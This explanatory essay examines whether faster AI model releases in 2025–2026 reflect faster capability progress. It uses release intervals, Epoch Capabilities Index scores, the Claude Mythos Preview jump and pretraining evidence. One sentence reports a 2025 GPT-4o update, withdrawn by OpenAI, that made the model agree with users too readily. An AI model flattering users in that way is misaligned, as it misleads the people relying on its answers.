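Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, followed by Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2. The average time between releases depends on which of these models you count as part of the same series.

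| Series | Intervals in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Opus only | 57, 60 | 58.5 |
| Fable only | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
| Opus and Fable | 12, 45, 39, 21, 48 | 33 |
| Opus, Fable and Sonnet 5.5 | 12, 45, 39, 21, 6, 42 | 27.5 |

In this period, Opus and Fable each went at least 57 days between versions, but when counted together they seem to get a new version every 33 days. Fable didn't exist before June 2026, so a count that includes it shows Anthropic speeding up sharply at that point. Anthropic was maintaining a second line, which takes staff and computing power but doesn't require either line to move faster. Segreto's average gap between Anthropic releases in 2026 is 29 days, half the usual Opus interval, and extra tiers probably account for much of the difference.

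Counting releases by name can also count the same model twice. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, whereas Mythos answers them for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

Segreto's rule of counting a same-day family once avoids that, but it makes the result depend on the launch schedule. OpenAI launched the three tiers of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day, so they count as one release. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but held back GPT-6 Sol and Luna until 22 September. Segreto had stopped counting by then, but under his rule the GPT-6 family would have counted as two releases.

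### New models under old names

A count by name also misses changes that developers make to a model without renaming it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, checked the offerings of eight developers against official records up to 1 October 2026. They found that Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and replaced it three days later with a version less prone to repeating itself. Programs that used the model kept calling it by the same name.

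On 29 September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol "after just 7 days" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both companies replaced a model within about a week, but only OpenAI's replacement counts as a new release. The two changes may have differed a lot in size, since Xiaomi was fixing a fault while Artificial Analysis credited GPT-6.1 Sol with intelligence close to Astra's. But version numbers don't measure the size of a change, and developers don't have to raise them when they change a model.

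ByteDance lets customers use either a dated version of its Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro model, which Wu and colleagues list as updated on 15 September, or a connection that switches to newer versions automatically. A model can keep its name even when an update has serious effects. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with users too readily, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

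Researchers who want to compare such versions have to make up their own names for them. Epoch AI adds a month to some models, as in "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)". In November 2024, Google named two experimental models by date, gemini-exp-1114 and gemini-exp-1121. Willison (2024) noted that they came a week apart and that each had spent time at the top of the Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A count by name would include both models, but a count by version number would include neither.

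Quiet updates make every count too low, but they distort the trend only if labs change how they label updates. OpenAI may have done this. It updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024 without giving it a new number, but a year later it went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in four weeks. If some recent point releases would once have been unnumbered updates, part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in labelling. Nobody outside the labs can say how much, because there is no complete public record of quiet updates. Such updates continued in 2026, as the cases at Xiaomi and ByteDance show.

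### Adding the labs together

Suppose four labs each release a flagship every 120 days. Together they release one every 30 days on average. If six more labs join them at the same pace, the ten release one every 12 days. The average time between releases across the industry has fallen by 60%, even though each lab still takes 120 days.

In July 2026, for example, xAI's Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 all appeared within eight days, according to Artificial Analysis. This would have looked like a sudden rush to someone following the whole industry. For OpenAI, though, it ended a slow period, since GPT-5.6 came 77 days after GPT-5.5, the company's longest interval of the year.

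Segreto accepts this point and calls the industry-wide acceleration "largely a composition effect". His figures support that less than he suggests. Between 2024 and 2026, his average gap between releases fell from 29 days to 8 for the industry, a factor of 3.6. Anthropic's average fell from 116 days to 29, a factor of 4, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, a factor of 2.9. If new labs had caused most of the change, Anthropic and OpenAI should have sped up far less than the industry. Pooling the labs explains why the industry's gap is much shorter than any single lab's, but the extra tiers and point releases that his rule counts at each lab contributed at least as much as pooling to the decline since 2024.

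### Where a count starts and stops

The venture investor Tunguz counts major labs' monthly releases from 1 November 2025 and finds no upward or downward trend. Segreto, who starts in March 2023, finds a steep rise in frequency. Both can be right, because Tunguz's sample begins almost exactly when a drop in the intervals between OpenAI's releases ended. Those intervals fell from more than three months to less than one between November and December 2025.

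The average also depends on the day the count ends. Segreto's count ends on 16 July 2026, the last day of the eight-day rush. If he counted Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 along with Kimi K3, ending nine days earlier would have left him with 20 releases in 188 days, and the average gap between releases in 2026 would have been about 9.4 days instead of 8.6.

Counting one model more or less can noticeably change a single lab's average gap between releases. Segreto's OpenAI average of 103 days in 2024 can rest on only three or four gaps. A lab with four gaps in 360 days averages 90 days, and counting one more model in that period lowers the average to 72. Previews regularly raise the question of whether to count a model. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched in February 2026, was still officially a preview on 1 October, so a rule that counts only finished products would still have excluded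 it on that date. Release trackers also contain errors. DemandSphere (2026), a search-analytics company that maintains one, corrected six release dates in a single check in April.

Extending the trend into the future magnifies small errors and choices. Segreto calculated when each lab would reach one release a day if the interval between its releases kept shrinking at the observed rate. He got about 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI. For Google, he got 2029 using the change in its fastest year, but using the change in 2026, Google would never reach one release a day.

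## Have models improved faster, or only in smaller and more frequent steps?

A lab that releases models twice as often may be improving them twice as fast, or it may be dividing the same progress into steps half the size. Telling the two apart takes a score for each model as well as a date. Over any series of releases,

rate of progress = average gain per release ÷ average interval between releases.

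The rate of improvement is the total gain divided by the total time, which equals the average gain per release divided by the average interval between releases. If both averages fall by half, the rate stays the same. Release dates give only the interval, so they cannot show by themselves whether the rate has changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to measure how much models have improved. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. A point has no meaning outside the index, and a five-point gain near the top of the scale may be harder to achieve, or more useful, than the same gain lower down.

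### OpenAI's steps since GPT-4

The table compares two periods at OpenAI. The first runs from GPT-4 through GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to o1-preview and o1, which are included because OpenAI's best models in late 2024 were reasoning models. The second period follows the GPT line. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except for GPT-6 Astra's. That model came out two days after Epoch AI collected the data, and Epoch AI later scored it at 167.

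| | GPT-4 to o1 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2026 |
| Total gain in points | 16.5 | 17 |
| Number of steps | 4 | 7 |
| Average gain per step | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average interval in days | 161 | 56 |
| Points per year | 9.3 | 15.8 |

OpenAI released models 2.9 times as often in the second period. Faster improvement and smaller steps between models contributed equally to that increase, each by a factor of about 1.7. By this measure, OpenAI's progress did speed up, but by much less than its release frequency.

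Even the factor of 1.7 depends heavily on one model.

| Step | Gain in points | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.9 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 5.9 | 56 |

GPT-6 Astra accounts for more than a third of the gain. If the second period ended with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate would be 12 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate, although releases would still be 56 days apart on average. Single steps are also too small to measure well. Epoch AI's 90% range is 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half of each range overlaps with the other.

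Progress was even more uneven in the first period. OpenAI gained 2.6 points in the 426 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 13.9 points in the 218 days from GPT-4o to o1. The second gain equals 23 points a year, well above the average for 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's fastest progress on this index therefore came in 2024, when its releases were still three or four months apart, and more than a year before the quick releases that Cowen based his argument on.

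### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A comparison of two periods depends on where each one starts and ends. In its report of April 2026, Epoch AI tried to avoid this by fitting curves to the whole record. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the time horizon from METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Epoch AI took its logarithm, because the horizon itself grows exponentially);
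- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve always fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's forecasts for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

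Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions overall across these three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other line. Some steadily steepening curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

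WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not aimed at work under the test's tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that showed acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

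Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check whether more frequent releases had created a false appearance of acceleration. The first version included only models that beat every earlier model on release, and the second included only the main numbered releases of the three big American labs. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth also has a value for every day, but the score rises in a straight line from one record to the next instead of staying flat until the new model appears.

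An invented example shows why the straight lines matter. Suppose a lab's models improve by exactly one point a month, and the lab releases a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. In the first year, the best publicly available score is on average three points behind what the lab could release. In the second year, it is only half a point behind. The average daily public score therefore rises by 14.5 points from one year to the next, although the lab's models improved by only 12. The extra 2.5 points come from faster releases narrowing the gap between the lab and the public, but they would show up in a fitted curve as faster progress.

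Drawing straight lines between releases removes the error in this example, because the lines match the lab's true progress exactly, and the measured rise is 12 points. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions of its data, so more frequent releases alone do not explain the acceleration it found.

### A straight line since September 2024

Progress sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024, but OpenAI's release intervals fell sharply only in November and December 2025. Because of this gap, Epoch AI's result supports the argument from release dates less than it might seem to.

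The later change is barely visible in the scores. Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line is fitted only to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release.

| | o1-mini to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Sep 2024 – Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 – Jun 2026 |
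| New records | 5 | 7 |
| Average gain in points | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Average interval in days | 66 | 44 |
| Points per year | 14.8 | 14.9 |

After August 2025, the time between new records fell by a third, and so did the size of each improvement. By the equation at the start of this section, the two must shrink by the same proportion if the rate of progress is constant. Across the industry, then, records became more frequent but progress did not speed up.

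The split date matters here too. GPT-5 is a fairer dividing point than GPT-5 Pro because it scored almost exactly on the trend line, while GPT-5 Pro scored about two points below it. Ending the first period two months later, with GPT-5 Pro, would give rates of 12.8 and 18.2 points a year. Those rates appear to show a clear acceleration, but starting the second period from an unusually low score exaggerates its rate.

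The index can rule out a doubling in the speed of progress in 2026, but not a modest gain from AI's help. The trend line rises from 155.8 on 1 January 2026 to 165.3 on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out. If progress had doubled in speed in January, the line would have reached about 175 by then. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on that day ends at 170.8, and Astra scored 167. A speed-up of a fifth would have taken the line to 167.2, which fits Astra's score slightly better than the unchanged trend does.

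The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reads the same index as evidence against acceleration. He found that a straight line fits the scores better than an exponential curve does, and concluded that progress described as relentless acceleration is "a straight line (at best)". His conclusion goes too far, because the shape of the line depends on the scale. METR's time horizon has tended to grow exponentially while the ECI rose in a straight line, though both measure the same models. AI could also be contributing more to its own development while the ECI rises steadily, if each further point takes more research than the last.

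The line shows that frequent new releases do not always advance the frontier. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max all followed within two months, but none beat that score.

### Counting only real advances

One response is to count only the models that are clearly better than their predecessors, as Mollick did in a timeline published on 30 May 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), the timeline includes only models that scored at least three points higher than their predecessors on the Artificial Analysis index, another score that combines several benchmarks. In a post reproduced in PulseAugur's *AI model releases accelerate driven by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mollick concluded that "meaningfully better AI releases are accelerating", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic.

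The filtered count is better evidence than a plain count because it excludes trivial updates, but it still depends on how much each model improves on the last. A lab that gains 14 points a year has one model on the timeline if it releases one model a year, and four if it releases four models that gain 3.5 points each. Its meaningful releases quadruple while its yearly progress stays the same. With a fifth model, the average gain would fall to 2.8 points, and if each model had to beat the one just before it by three points, the lab could disappear from the timeline.

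A three-point rule can also be applied to Epoch AI's scores, although three points there are not the same as three points on Mollick's index. Under this rule, an OpenAI model qualifies if it beats the last qualifying model by three points. Starting from GPT-4 and excluding the expensive Pro versions, the qualifying models are o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, at intervals of 548, 96, 120, 239, 84, 126 and 56 days. The intervals again drop sharply with the reasoning models of 2024. After that they vary widely, and only the last one hints at a faster pace.

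GPT-5 fails this test by 0.06 points and GPT-5.3-Codex by 0.09, far less than the uncertainty in their scores. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 points would include both and drop GPT-5.4, splitting the 239-day gap into gaps of 113 and 126 days. A timeline that depends on such small differences can show roughly how often large advances occur, but not whether the pace changed from one year to the next.

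In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) count any improvement in a lab's score, however small. They built a simulation of the market for AI models and needed a realistic figure for how often a lab's test results improve. Their measure, K_advance, is the average time between successive dates on which a lab beat its own previous best score on a given benchmark.

They calculated it from Epoch AI's benchmark archive for 2023 to 2026. They left out four benchmarks where scores changed much more often than labs release flagship models, because of resubmissions, minor variants or constant updates to the test. For three older benchmarks where the leading models had nearly maxed out, they stopped counting at the last real advance. These are the results for five labs, using every benchmark on which each has a record.

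| Lab | Median K_advance in months | Mean in months | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 8 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 9 |

OpenAI typically beat its own record on a benchmark about every 78 days, and Anthropic about every 88. OpenAI's mean time between records is much higher than its median because the company went a long time without progress on a few benchmarks. Meta's figure is less reliable than those of the three largest labs because Dave and colleagues had Meta's results on only nine benchmarks.

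K_advance is useful for comparing labs, but it provides little evidence of acceleration. Each figure pools more than three years, so it can't show whether advances became more frequent during that time. Any improvement counts, however small, so a lab could also lower its K_advance by releasing the same progress in smaller pieces. A measure has to include the size of the gain to detect faster progress.

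### Why compare models at least three months apart?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a measure that does. They wanted a common warning threshold for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, one that outsiders could check at any company. Their formula divides the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases:

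r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C is a model's score, for which they suggest the ECI, and t is its release date. They divide r, the rate of improvement between two models, by the company's normal rate, r₀, which they take from a fixed period in the past. If the baseline moved with recent progress, it would rise during a steady acceleration, and the ratio might never look unusual. A company crosses the threshold if it improves at least five times as fast as normal between two models released at least three months apart.

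The three months come from the companies' safety policies. OpenAI's policy describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's describes a doubling of the rate, or two years of normal progress in one. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's policy describes 15 months of normal progress in three months, which is 12 months more than usual. Anthropic's describes 24 months of normal progress in a year, which is also 12 months more than usual.

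The minimum also protects against noise, because over a short interval a small error in either model's score causes a large error in the annual rate. GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points on GPT-5.1 in 28 days, or 48 points a year. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.3 points on GPT-5.3-Codex in the same length of time, or about 3.5 points a year. OpenAI's research is very unlikely to have slowed to a fourteenth of its speed between December and March.

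A strict three-month minimum between compared models would fail at a lab that releases a model every two months, since no model would be three months newer than the one before it. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow a model to be compared with an earlier one. They count only models that beat all of the company's previous scores. For GPT-6 Astra, the natural comparison is GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 and came out 133 days earlier. This gives a rate of 14.5 points a year, almost exactly the industry's trend since 2024, whereas a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol gives 39.

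The formula detects faster progress but not its cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also risen, and whether the company used much more computing power. The formula is also backward-looking, because a new model can't have contributed to the gain it represents. A company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company.

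### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest candidate for a sudden acceleration in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not release it to the public, and the table of release dates leaves it out. The system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, has a section on how the company's models have improved over time.

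That section uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Until Mythos Preview, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen over time in a nearly straight line. A comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the jump, quotes Anthropic's later calculation that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months earlier than expected from that trend.

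Anthropic also calculated how much steeper the line had become by fitting two straight segments that meet at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the line bends at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, if it bends at Opus 4.6. The later segment in each case rests on very few models, and moving the bend by one model more than doubles the factor. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne notes that most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

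Anterola and colleagues applied their own formula to the scores in Anthropic's chart. Their three-month rule excluded Opus 4.6 as too recent, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher, a gain of 43.6 points a year. This is 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 16.4, and about half of what their threshold requires. By their equivalence, the gain exceeded normal progress by about seven months' worth, and the threshold requires twelve. Using Opus 4.6 despite the rule raises the ratio to 3.29.

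On Epoch AI's scale, the jump almost disappears. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview and adds that even this is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 159.5 that day, with a 90% range from 156.6 to 164.1. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* questions the writer Ramez Naam's conversion to this scale, made with the help of a Claude model, because it gives Claude 3 Opus a score that doesn't match the public one.

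The two pictures differ mainly in what they compare the model with. Both rest on the same scores from Anthropic, as a reader pointed out under Todd's article. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the industry's trend and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below, so a model 1.5 points above the trend is a big jump for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry. Catching up with rivals is real progress, but a company can't keep improving at that speed once it has caught up.

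Other tests have not settled the question. METR's time horizon might have, but the longest task in its test takes 30 hours, which is shorter than the result of about 40 hours that Todd expected and the 87 hours that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* expected. The case for a jump is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks and finds a major advance in writing exploits, programs that turn a software weakness into an attack. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the same article says some of the cyber results are compatible with either a model exactly on trend or one several months ahead.

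Even if a jump was real, AI's help may not have caused it. Todd thinks chance or an unusually large increase in computing power for training is a more likely explanation than a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is direct testimony, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer and did not publish the details.

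Later releases suggest that Mythos Preview was a single large step. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only one point above Anthropic's old trend line, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. Claude Fable 5, released nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, about 1.5 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. Even at the lower of Anthropic's two steeper slopes, the gain would have been about five points.

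Anthropic announced a model that advanced its frontier by several months and released another, Opus 4.7, that did not advance it. The two events were nine days apart, but a count of public releases includes only Opus 4.7.

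## How many releases rest on a new pretraining run?

If most of the quick releases of 2025 and 2026 reused existing base models instead of pretraining new ones, the shorter intervals partly reflect a change in what the labs were releasing, and are weaker evidence that AI was doing the labs' work. DeepSeek publishes enough to show which of its own models reused a base model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't, so outsiders have to guess about theirs.

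### One base model, several releases

Pretraining produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, which the developer can copy as often as it likes. Each round of post-training starts from a copy. One team can train a copy to reason at length, and six months later another team can start from the same file with better training exercises.

DeepSeek did this on a large scale within a single release. For its fourth generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained the base model into separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It then trained one model to imitate all of them and released that model.

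Post-training takes little compute mainly because it uses far less data than pretraining, in which a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the compute used for the previous generation in GPU hours (one chip working for one hour).

| Stage of training DeepSeek-V3 | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Days on all 2,048 chips |
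|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 |

The last column assumes that each stage used the whole cluster. By these figures, pretraining took more than 500 times as much computing as post-training.

That ratio understates the work involved in post-training. The figures cover only the official training and leave out earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason by having it learn from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours presumably don't include the time spent training that model.

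*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, states that post-training the largest version took about nine days. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, because theory gives little guidance on which will work for a particular base model. Pretraining still used most of the GPU hours.

Producing a new model takes longer than the nine days of computing, because somebody has to prepare the exercises and data beforehand and test the result afterwards.

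### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, then post-trained V3's base model to make R1, its reasoning model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, lists both at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. For V3.1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base further instead of starting again, and it built V3.2 on V3.1. The comparison DeepSeek published with V4 lists the same two parameter counts for V3.2's base model.

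DeepSeek pretrained V4 from scratch. It trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Pretraining V4-Pro took about three times as much computing as pretraining V3, based on a rough estimate that multiplies active parameters by tokens.

| Model | Release | Base model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | New | Confirmed |
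| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | V3's | Confirmed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | V3's, trained further | Confirmed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | V3.1's, trained further | Confirmed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | New | Confirmed |

Two of these five releases each rest on a new pretraining run. DeepSeek released those two models 484 days apart, about twice the 233 days between V2 and V3. Yet the four releases after V3 came 121 days apart on average. DeepSeek could reach that pace without faster research by making more releases from each base model.

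DeepSeek was working on V3 and R1 at the same time, and V3 had already learned from an R1-series model before its own release. The 25 days between the two releases therefore don't measure how quickly post-training can turn one model into another.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI seems to have shifted its effort towards post-training at about the same time. Each whole-number GPT used to take around 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

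Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to the economics of pretraining and post-training. Until recently, developers trained most language models with about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training compute effectively. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less.

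Epoch AI illustrates this with round figures of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. Tripling the pretraining spending would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training spending would cost another $4 million. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's overall performance.

These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, not OpenAI's accounts. The tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark, and Epoch AI estimates in a footnote that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

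OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the new kind of post-training, but a large model is slow and expensive to train this way, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and data than it had time for. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

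Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to a shortage of chips as well. Companies didn't have enough chips to scale up pretraining while also serving customers and running experiments. They also didn't have enough in one place to do the largest runs efficiently. OpenAI could have waited another year for a bigger GPT-5.

If Epoch AI is right, some of the speed of 2025 came from easy improvements that nobody had made before. Willison recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of that year using reinforcement learning to improve the code their models wrote, which a lab can do without help from AI.

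Post-training compute also can't keep growing at the same rate for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training stage that starts with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it after that would take a lot of compute. The estimate may be too high, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found after the release of OpenAI's o3 that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pretraining. Even so, Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that the growth would become unsustainable in not much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

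### How outsiders guess at the base model

The best evidence of a new pretraining run is a clear statement from the developer. GPT-4.5 undoubtedly had one, because OpenAI's engineers talked publicly about pretraining it, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect saying that they couldn't have trained it on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4.

Other statements are vaguer. When GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new class of intelligence" and the product of two years of research, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's chief scientist finds AI's pace surprisingly slow, promises to fix that*. TokenFeed is a summary site and not a strong source. Brockman also called the model "a beginning point". These descriptions would fit a new base model, but they could also be marketing.

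When a developer doesn't say whether a release rests on a new pretraining run, people look at the knowledge cut-off, the date at which the model's training data ends. A later cut-off suggests new pretraining, but a developer can also move the date by training an old base model further on recent text. An unchanged cut-off doesn't rule out a new run, because a developer can pretrain a second model on data it has already collected.

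A new tokenizer is better evidence of a new pretraining run. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a model learns a separate set of numbers for each token, so a developer that changes the tokenizer has to retrain at least part of the model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer, according to O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch May 2026* (2026). That suggests a new base model, though a long stretch of further training on the old one might have been enough. Outsiders can't infer anything from an unchanged tokenizer, since DeepSeek pretrained V4 from scratch but kept V3's tokenizer, with a few special tokens added.

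A high price can indicate a much larger model. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices of $5 and $15. Price cuts are harder to interpret, because they might reflect either a smaller model or more efficient computation. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rate. Laurence reports in *OpenAI et Anthropic lancent leurs nouveaux modèles en même temps* that OpenAI attributes the cut to better methods of running the model and reusing earlier computation.

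It is also unclear whether Claude Opus 5.5 rests on a new pretraining run. It costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 and writes more than 30% faster, according to Computertrends' *OpenAI a Anthropic zlevňují AI. Firmy už nehledají jen nejvýkonnější modely*. Anthropic may have pretrained a smaller model, found a better way to run the old one, or run it on better chips. Nvidia claims that its new chips cut the cost per token of running models like GPT-5.5 by up to 35 times, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

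A short interval between releases can't show that a lab reused a base model, though many people treat it as a sign that the update is small. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, described GPT-5.5, which came out about six weeks after GPT-5.4, as part of a move to continuous, incremental updates. Brockman said the same model took two years of research. Both can be true, because one team can spend months pretraining a new base model while another keeps releasing versions of the old one. The new model can then come out a few weeks after the last of those versions.

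### The closed labs, model by model

In late 2025, SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. It contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had completed such runs on its own chips.

The claim is consistent with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained and sold in 2025, only because of the words "successful" and "broadly deployed". GPT-4.5's output price was at least ten times GPT-4o's, too high for it to become most people's everyday model, and Lockwood thinks it "turned out to be not very interesting". The claim also covers only full-scale runs, so OpenAI could have pretrained a smaller base model for GPT-5 without contradicting it. It doesn't cover models released since the claim was made, such as GPT-5.5. It is weaker than the version that often circulates, in which every GPT-5 model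 is GPT-4o with more post-training.

In the next table, "confirmed" means that the developer has said whether the release rests on a new pretraining run, "inferred" means that public evidence suggests an answer, and "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The rows for Google start with Gemini 3.

| Model | Base model | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New | Confirmed | OpenAI presented it as one new model trained on text, images and sound |
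| o1 | GPT-4o's | Inferred | SemiAnalysis describes it as GPT-4o after reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.5 | New | Confirmed | OpenAI's engineers described its pretraining |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | No new full-scale run | Inferred | SemiAnalysis's claim, and Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | – | Unknown | Released after SemiAnalysis made its claim |
| GPT-5.5 | New | Inferred | Brockman's remarks |
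| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Unknown | |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Unknown | A new whole number, and Epoch AI's forecast of a larger run |
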